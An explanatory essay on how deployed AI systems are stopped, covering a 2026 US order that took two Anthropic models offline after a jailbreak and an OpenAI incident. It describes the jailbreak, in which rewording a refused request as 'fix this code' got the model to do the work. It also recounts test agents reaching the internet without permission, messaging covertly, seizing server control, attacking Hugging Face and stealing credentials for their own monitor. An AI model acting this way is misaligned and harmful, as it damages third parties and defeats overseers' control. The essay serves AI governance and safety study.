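# Emergency Stops for Deployed AI: Fast State Orders and Developer Review

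## How a deployed AI system is stopped and who can order it

An emergency stop for AI is a decision to halt an AI system, or part of what it does, while people are already using it, because something appears to have gone wrong. It comes after the safety tests that developers run before a release, and it is separate from proposals to slow down AI research. The company that built the system (its developer) can stop it, either on its own initiative or because a government tells it to. A government can also try to stop it without the company. Much of the argument about emergency stops is over whether people are more afraid that companies will be slow or that governments will be mistaken. The argument became a practical one in June 2026, when a letter from the US Commerce Department led the developer Anthropic to take its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Rozenshtein (2026) analysed the letter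 three days later in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

### Where a hosted model runs

When a person types a question into a chatbot, the app sends the text to a data centre. Specialised chips there hold the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) and use them to calculate an answer. Running a finished model in this way is called inference. A model is hosted if its developer keeps the weights to itself and lets others use the model only through an app or an API, an interface through which other companies' software can send requests.

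A developer may not own the machines that run its models. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models, which customers can also use through Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. This is why Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, says there is no single plug to pull.

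A developer stops a hosted model mostly through software. It can end inference, so that the servers no longer answer requests for that model. It can revoke the accounts or access keys of one user, one group or everyone. Or it can withdraw one version and move its customers back to an older one.

A developer can restrict a deployed AI model in many ways without fully shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) includes an early catalogue of the options, from mild to severe. The mildest include blocking particular users and capping the number of prompts per hour. Stronger options include filtering dangerous outputs and removing the model's ability to browse the web or use other tools. The most severe are pulling the model from the market, cutting power to the relevant part of the data centre, and destroying the model. Steps short of a full shutdown are graduated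 measures, and they are useful because a full shutdown also harms people who did nothing wrong. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it can break products other firms have built on the model and, in some industries, cause deaths. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company that finds its model being misused brings back an hourly limit on prompts for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services.

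Agents are harder to stop than chatbots. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as sending email, editing files or placing orders. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, identifies at least six places where someone could interrupt an agent.

| Place to interrupt | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
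| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still go through |
| The agent's access to tools | The business using the agent | The program may retry, or find another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That business, or a cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with tool requests already sent |
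| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use: export controls cover buying them, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems, and possibly damaged logs |

Stopping the system at any of these places does not recall an email it has sent or reverse a payment it has made. Different parties also control the stop at different places, so the party with the legal right to order a stop may not control any of them.

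### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

All of this assumes that the developer controls the copies. Some developers publish their model's weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on machines of their choice. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that a host can monitor and limit use of its own model, revoke access, update the safeguards, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the copy, remove its safety features, build it into an agent, and pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

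The developer of an open-weight model can take down its official download page, but copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore describes releasing weights as irreversible. A host can roll out a fix to all its users at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer an update and hope that people install it. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their framework because they judged the restrictions largely unenforceable for such models.

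A state can still seize or unplug a machine it finds running a dangerous copy, but this leaves other copies running. The problem extends beyond weak or outdated systems. The *International AI Safety Report* put the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

### The direct and the developer-mediated channel

A state can stop a hosted model either through its developer or directly. The direct channel is any route that does not need the developer's agreement or action. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives the example of authorities shutting down a data centre in which an AI system is running out of control, and describes this as relatively straightforward technically, provided the system is contained in data centres. The channel is still direct if a ministry orders a cloud company or an electricity supplier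 to cut off the machines, because the developer has no say in it, even though a private firm does the work.

In the developer-mediated channel, the state asks or orders the developer to stop its system. A request and an order are very different in law, but in both cases the developer carries out the stop. American "kill switch" proposals can also work this way. The German broadcaster DW described one as giving the Department of Homeland Security authority to order a private company to shut down a model or tool.

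Existing AI law relies heavily on companies. Perez examined forty instruments, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding requirement about stopping in only seven. Three of those (in the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam) deal with a system in operation, and none of the forty covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. A government that wants to use the direct channel will therefore probably have to rely on a legal power that legislators wrote for another purpose.

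Under Korea's rule, the head of any central government agency may require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply "in the absence of good cause", so somebody at the company has to decide whether it has good cause. This is developer review, the developer's own check of the facts, the law and the consequences before it stops a system.

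### Four times to measure

Comparing the speed of stops across cases requires timing each part of a stop separately, because any part can be the slow one. Detection time runs from the start of the danger until someone notices it. Decision time runs from then until those in charge decide to stop the system. Execution time is how long the stop takes to carry out. If the stop proves unnecessary, restoration time is how long it stays in place before someone lifts it.

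O'Brien and colleagues similarly divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, but their execution stage includes the decision to stop the system, which is where the two channels differ most. In the developer-mediated channel, the ministry decides to send the order, and then the company decides whether to obey it. The direct channel removes the company's decision, but it may lengthen execution because officials first have to find out which machines to switch off and who runs them.

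A company can also limit its decision time in advance. According to Axios, responders at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, must now pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Under such a rule, responders who are still undecided at the deadline must stop the system rather than leave it running.

### What slows developer review, and what it can catch

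Slow legal review is one of three bottlenecks that recur in arguments against relying on developers. Before cutting off anyone's access, a company may want its lawyers to confirm that the order is binding and that obeying it will not breach customer contracts. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write the right to restrict service into those contracts beforehand, which would let lawyers do at least part of this review before an emergency.

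Unavailable staff can also delay a stop. The campaign group ControlAI, in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, imagines a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system and needs hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. ControlAI offers no measured times to support this scenario. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks every organisation to state publicly who can stop an agent that is already running, as opposed to recommending a stop or requesting a delay. Outsiders can check whether a company has done this, and a company that has not decided who has this power is unlikely to decide quickly in an emergency.

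The last bottleneck is that companies are reluctant to shut down a commercial product. A shutdown loses the company money and damages its reputation, may bring lawsuits, and can drive customers to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but they add that hardly anyone had yet built anything on either. Both withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of how a company would treat a model that thousands of businesses depend on.

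A developer, however, may notice three defects in an order before it obeys. The first is that the order rests on wrong facts. The developer has the usage records and knows the model, and may be able to show that the suspicious traffic came from somewhere else. Perez observes that regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate models, so for now the developer will often be the best-informed party. But it also has the most to lose from a stop, which gives it a conflict of interest.

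Review can also reveal that the office that signed the order has no legal power to issue it, or that the order did not come from that office. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A person who called the ministry to confirm the order would probably catch a trick like that.

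Improper motive is the hardest of the three to establish, because an official who wants to silence a critic or help a rival firm will not say so in the order. A company lawyer who receives a strange order could look for indirect signs using the tests for illegitimate uses of power in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic wrote the tests for Claude, and they cover process (whether the person followed fair and lawful methods), accountability (whether a court or an election can check the power) and transparency (whether the action is open or concealed).

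A court or an independent panel could check an order for the same defects, either before the stop or afterwards while the order stays in force. The reasons for checking an order therefore do not necessarily justify letting the developer check it.

### Late stops and wrongful stops

A late stop is one that was justified but came after avoidable harm. Suppose a gang is using a hosted model to break into medical clinics' computers. A national cyber agency notices at four on a Friday afternoon, and at five it asks the developer to close the gang's accounts. The engineer on duty could do this in ten minutes but needs approval from a lawyer, who doesn't read the message until nine on Monday morning. In the meantime the gang locks the records of eleven more clinics. Almost all of the delay comes from the decision, which takes 65 hours, 64 of them after the agency makes its request.

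A wrongful stop is one that a state orders on mistaken facts, without legal authority or for an improper purpose. Suppose a ministry learns that attackers used an AI model against a water company, and it orders the developer named in the first report to shut its model down. The developer obeys within the hour, but the attackers had used a downloaded copy of a different model, so the attack continues. A hospital that relied on the developer's hosted model to translate for its patients goes without it for the four days the ministry needs to correct its mistake. This stop is wrongful even though the ministry and the developer acted in good faith. An order that averts real harm is also wrongful if it comes from an office with no power to give it.

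Even an escalator's stop button can go unpressed in an emergency or be pressed needlessly. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But a needless stop can throw riders off their feet, so Washington's transit authority at first avoided drawing attention to its buttons. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

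Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reports from a public database of AI incidents. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 reports he kept, no stop occurred, which suggests that inaction is the usual outcome when an AI system does harm. The reports provide little evidence of how common wrongful stops are, because the database covers harm done by AI rather than harm done by switching it off.

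### Whom should the AI system itself obey?

A system may also be corrigible, meaning that it is disposed to accept correction, including shutdown, from those entitled to give it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) traces the definition to a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) separates a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. This leaves open who counts as legitimate, which matters because, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, whoever may correct a system could also turn it towards narrow private interests. For Claude, Anthropic gives its own official decision-making processes the final say on safety when those who instruct the model disagree. Anthropic treats government regulation as a legitimate influence on those processes,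 so a state's order would normally reach Claude through the company. Claude does not owe this deference to thieves who steal its weights or to a faction inside Anthropic that bypasses the official processes.

Suppose a ministry orders a stop and the developer, after an honest review, concludes that the order is unlawful. Should a corrigible system defer to the ministry, because it speaks for the public, or to the developer, because it trained the system and is responsible for it? The system could defer to whichever side a court supports, but it has to either stop or keep running before the court rules. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats such conflicts as partly a governance choice, which engineers cannot settle alone.

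## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The US government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through their developer, Anthropic. Officials decided in about a day and Anthropic complied in less than five hours, but the public did not get Fable 5 back for nearly three weeks.

### From launch to warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general release with strict safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for companies that defend important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the general public those abilities.

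Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told government officials about the launch date several times and that they did not object.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a quarrel over who could use an earlier version of Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut the firm off quickly when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government was therefore already considering this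 remedy when Amazon's warning arrived.

Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of the launch, and Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions says instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to Axios.

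### The calls and the deadline on 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". The official did not say what the NSA had tested. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official later said that the government had also done its own tests, but did not say when. Officials had roughly a day to make any checks before the order.

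The administration and Anthropic disagree about how that day went. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon. Anthropic offered other senior leaders in the meantime, and Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes, the person said. Officials said they had heard he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic flatly denied. Amodei then took part in three calls with about half a dozen officials in total.

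Accounts also differ on when the 90-minute deadline began. Anthropic's source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that the caller did not describe. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* puts the start at the formal order, at about 5:20 pm. The earlier start is more likely because Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the order, and Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, which leaves no room for a 90-minute grace period. But most of the evidence for the earlier start comes from Anthropic's side. If the 90 minutes began at 1 pm, they ended at 2:30, almost three hours before the government made its demand binding.

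Whether Anthropic refused depends partly on what officials asked for. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and asked only for Fable 5 to come down, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic did not withdraw the model that afternoon. Asking it to "fix or withdraw" within 90 minutes was in practice a request to withdraw, since the eventual fix took more than two weeks to satisfy the government.

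Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

### How a rule about foreigners stopped the models for everyone

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. The bureau can privately inform a single company by letter that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never before used one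 this broadly.

A letter of this kind is fast because it skips two stages of review. Rozenshtein explains that it imposes the licence requirement at once, without the public comment period that comes before an ordinary regulation. It also needs no agreement from other departments, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say in an ordinary licence application. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, so Anthropic had to comply before contesting the order.

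Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners inside the United States, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home country. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could not cut off foreigners alone. The order also covered the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a restriction could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

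A US official's account suggests that Lutnick intended the worldwide shutdown, though it could look like a drafting accident. According to Axios, Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to cut off Americans' access too.

The administration could probably have issued a narrower order, especially for Mythos 5. It had approved a list of organisations for the earlier Mythos model, and on 26 June it used a new list to restore partial access. It could have exempted the organisations on a similar list on 12 June. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, but Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who already faced fewer safeguards, so the jailbreak alone was a weak reason to cut those partners off.

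The government may have had another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan wrote that the evidence for this suspicion was unclear, and that an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised it in talks with the company.

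### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government had some reason to take Amazon's report seriously. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the finding hurt Anthropic. Officials also had an answer to the complaint that they had singled Anthropic out. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, the same bypass is more dangerous in a stronger model. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

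Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it unlocked one specific behaviour. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, one that would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass.

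Anthropic published further tests on 30 June and reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had much to gain from this result, but the government had Amazon's findings and could repeat the tests.

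Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. This is a fair complaint about the procedure, but Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak, and by the evening of 12 June Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It still lacked the government's own reasoning, including whatever the NSA had found.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's report. She describes it in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which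 took several manual steps.

Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work and should never have led to an export control. Programmers need to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she argued that no developer could remove a model's ability to do this without making it worse at defence. Her conclusion calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. More than a hundred security experts also asked the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the report, so their letter is better evidence of how defenders use these models than of what Amazon found.

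Her argument that there was no bypass is less convincing, because Fable 5 refused a request in one wording and did much of the same work in another. Fortune's *Fix this code* (2026) points out that the model had to find the vulnerabilities in order to repair them, so an attacker might be able to use the same process. It is harder to tell whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that other models did not. Anthropic's tests suggest that it gave no advantage on the examples in Amazon's report. But those examples were all known or planted flaws, so the tests could not show whether the same request would lead Fable 5 to undiscovered flaws in real software, which is where a Mythos-class model would be most dangerous. The NSA may have tested this, but the government has not published its evidence.

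### The legal doubts and the Legion suit

Even if the jailbreak was dangerous, Lutnick may have lacked the legal power to give the order. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, is more sceptical.

The regulation Lutnick cited deals with military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But his order covered foreigners from every country, and he did not identify the military-intelligence use that concerned him.

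Another question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The deemed export rule applies only to a "release" of technology to a foreigner, and a Fable 5 user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. The essay's case against the government draws on the bureau's earlier position that potential access to technology is not a release, and on its treatment of cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The House also seems to have seen a gap. Rozenshtein notes that in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

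The government's best reply is probably that people can copy a model through distillation, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make an answer from Fable 5 a release. Lutnick could instead have argued that some answers are controlled technology, but he imposed the requirement on the models as a whole.

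There are also doubts about procedure. Lutnick relied in part on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked whether the department had followed the statute's required interagency and public notice process. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic and whether they had given the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

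One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada, the kind of users the order targeted. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It argued that the order went beyond the export statute. It also argued, as the Harvard essay notes, that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate law protects from some controls.

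The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling or dismissal was publicly known by early December 2026. A court may now decide there is nothing left to rule on. Legion could answer that the government claims the power to impose such controls again, but its customers and developers already have the model back, so the case is no longer urgent. After-the-fact review was available in principle, but it did not visibly help end this stop.

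### What Anthropic did to get the models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only refining its changes, but the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA judged that the changes were not enough, a US official told Axios. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Daily talks later resumed, with co-founder Tom Brown in a leading role.

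Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to the organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 until 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July.

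The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks requests that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the original safeguards were already very good, which casts some doubt on the government's reason for the order.

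Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic's promises went well beyond fixing the flaw Amazon found. They gave the government a say in future releases, which it could not have required under the voluntary framework in Trump's executive order of 2 June.

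### What the shutdown cost users

Anthropic's other models kept working, so its customers could switch to those weaker models. But the order still harmed people with no connection to the jailbreak. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute lost access to systems it was testing. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5. Glasswing's members lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, so the order may have helped some attackers while it was in force.

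Legion's description of its own harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" seems exaggerated, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few businesses could have come to depend on it in that time. A similar order against a model that had been in use for a year would do far more damage. The new classifier also does lasting harm by blocking harmless requests more often during everyday coding, as Anthropic admits and as one would expect from Moussouris's argument.

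### Which steps were fast, and what another day could have shown

| Step | Start and end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Launch on 9 June to Jassy's warning to officials on 11 June | About two days |
| Decision | Jassy's warning to the letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June | About one day |
| Execution | The letter to the loss of access at about 10 pm | Less than five hours |
| Restoration of Mythos 5 for approved organisations | Shutdown to the letter of 26 June | 14 days |
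| Restoration of Fable 5 | Shutdown to 1 July | Nearly 19 days |

The decision was fast for a government, especially one that consulted several departments and the developer first. Anthropic's resistance delayed it by a little over four hours if the first demand came at 1 pm, and by longer if officials had been pressing the company since early morning. Execution was also reasonably fast, at nearly five hours. That would be a long time during a live attack, but Anthropic did not wait for a court ruling or written evidence. Developer review slowed the voluntary request much more than the binding order.

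Restoring access took roughly a hundred times as long as carrying out the order. This was partly because the Commerce Department could impose the order alone, whereas several agency heads approved the changes before it ended. Lutnick also set no deadline for reviewing the order. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. Anthropic still had to find out through negotiation what would be enough.

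One more day would have been enough to run the most useful check, which was to give Amazon's examples to other models. Anthropic had already done some of this by the evening of 12 June, and government testers could have repeated it independently. They could also have tried the technique on real software with no known flaws, although a day might have been too short for a clear answer. An outside expert could have read the report, and officials could have asked whether Mythos 5 needed to be in the order. Resolving the suspicion about China and the question of what counts as an export would have taken longer.

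Waiting another day would have left Fable 5 open to the same bypass, which anyone could have tried during the previous three days. On the public evidence, the added risk was small, because weaker models could do everything Amazon had demonstrated. But the officials may have known more. If the NSA had seen the technique produce new attacks on real systems, stopping Fable 5 that night was justified, and the government's mistake was sharing so little of its evidence with the company that had to fix the problem.

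## How long OpenAI took to stop its own models: two incidents

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline because the government ordered it to, but OpenAI has twice stopped its own models without an order. In July 2026 it shut down a test after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The delays in both cases were OpenAI's own, since it had no order to check and no official to argue with.

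The Hugging Face intrusion happened during an internal test involving two models that were not serving the public. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The other was a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol running without the safeguards that customers' copies have. OpenAI could have ended the test without interrupting service to customers, so this should have been an easy case for a fast stop.

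### What people knew and what OpenAI did

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. OpenAI had an incentive to present itself favorably, but it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings. Hugging Face had published its own timeline a month earlier.

| Date (2026) | What people knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board | Did not stop the activity |
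| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal software server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began a rebuild |
| 7 July | Responders had blocked the flaw they knew about | Resumed the hacking tests |
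| 11–13 July | Hugging Face was under attack, and OpenAI had not noticed | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party's AI agent | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence | Blocked the test entirely and cut the agents' network access |
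| 21 July | | Told the public |

### The failure to decide on 27 June

OpenAI noticed the problem quickly. Agents took administrator control of the server on the evening of 26 June, and the alert came the next day. The responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. They also saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. Although they had much of the relevant information, they advised against a stop.

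OpenAI does not explain this advice. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to behave like hackers, so signs of hacking could look like the test working as intended. Another is that the responders were looking for a different kind of problem. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the July intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models choosing unacceptable ways to solve hard tasks. A security team checking for an outside break-in will be reassured to find that the activity comes from the company's own test.

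The on-call staff also lacked a rule telling them when to stop a run. The report says they "advised", which leaves it unclear who had the final word, and OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides in such cases. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

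Stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were in later runs and used a different flaw. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July but resumed the tests two days later, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again. An earlier stop followed by an equally quick restart could easily have ended the same way.

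The restart on 7 July was therefore the more damaging mistake. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating, though another team had seen this in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June. They fixed a broken server without asking why the agents had broken it. If OpenAI had ordered a full stop until someone had gathered what the different teams knew, it would have lost some research time and, at worst, delayed a release.

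OpenAI may have been reluctant to accept even that drawback. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed executives to say the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, so this is good evidence that commercial pressure weakened the monitoring. It is weaker evidence that the same pressure affected the June advice, since the on-call staff may not have been thinking about the release schedule.

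### Eleven days without an alert

From 8 July, the problem was detection. The agents had internet access for eleven and a half days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the whole attack on Hugging Face took place in that time. Hugging Face itself stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI stopped the agents on 19 July, six days too late to prevent any of that harm.

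The volume of testing partly explains the delay. Reuters, in a report carried by CTech, cited four people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that the company often runs several tests at once and that each produces too much data for employees to watch in real time. OpenAI had automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running them on these tests.

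OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch a new case. The estimate also covers only detection, and a timely alert to the on-call staff in June made no difference.

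The second alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco), and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. They had no sign at the time of the alert of a link to Hugging Face, so some investigation was reasonable. But the agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own cloud systems, and at 14:43 they stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Responders could have prevented the theft by pausing the tests before investigating.

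The June alert, the server failure on 4 July (a national holiday) and the start of the attack on Hugging Face all fell on Saturdays. Thin staffing may have slowed the response, although OpenAI puts more weight on unclear procedures. Agents don't slow down at night or on weekends, so a developer that depends on people to stop them needs staff available at all hours.

Carrying out the stop also took longer than one might expect, given that OpenAI controlled every machine involved. An administrator account that an agent had created on 19 July stayed in place until 00:55 the next morning. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, but then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Some of the delay arose because OpenAI widened the stop from one test to a whole family of models, but the last version seems to have been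 a copy that it had overlooked.

### Could a government have ordered a stop sooner?

Before 11 July, only OpenAI staff had seen the warning signs. On 6 July the company reported a security flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software and could repair it. There is no sign that any state body knew about the test.

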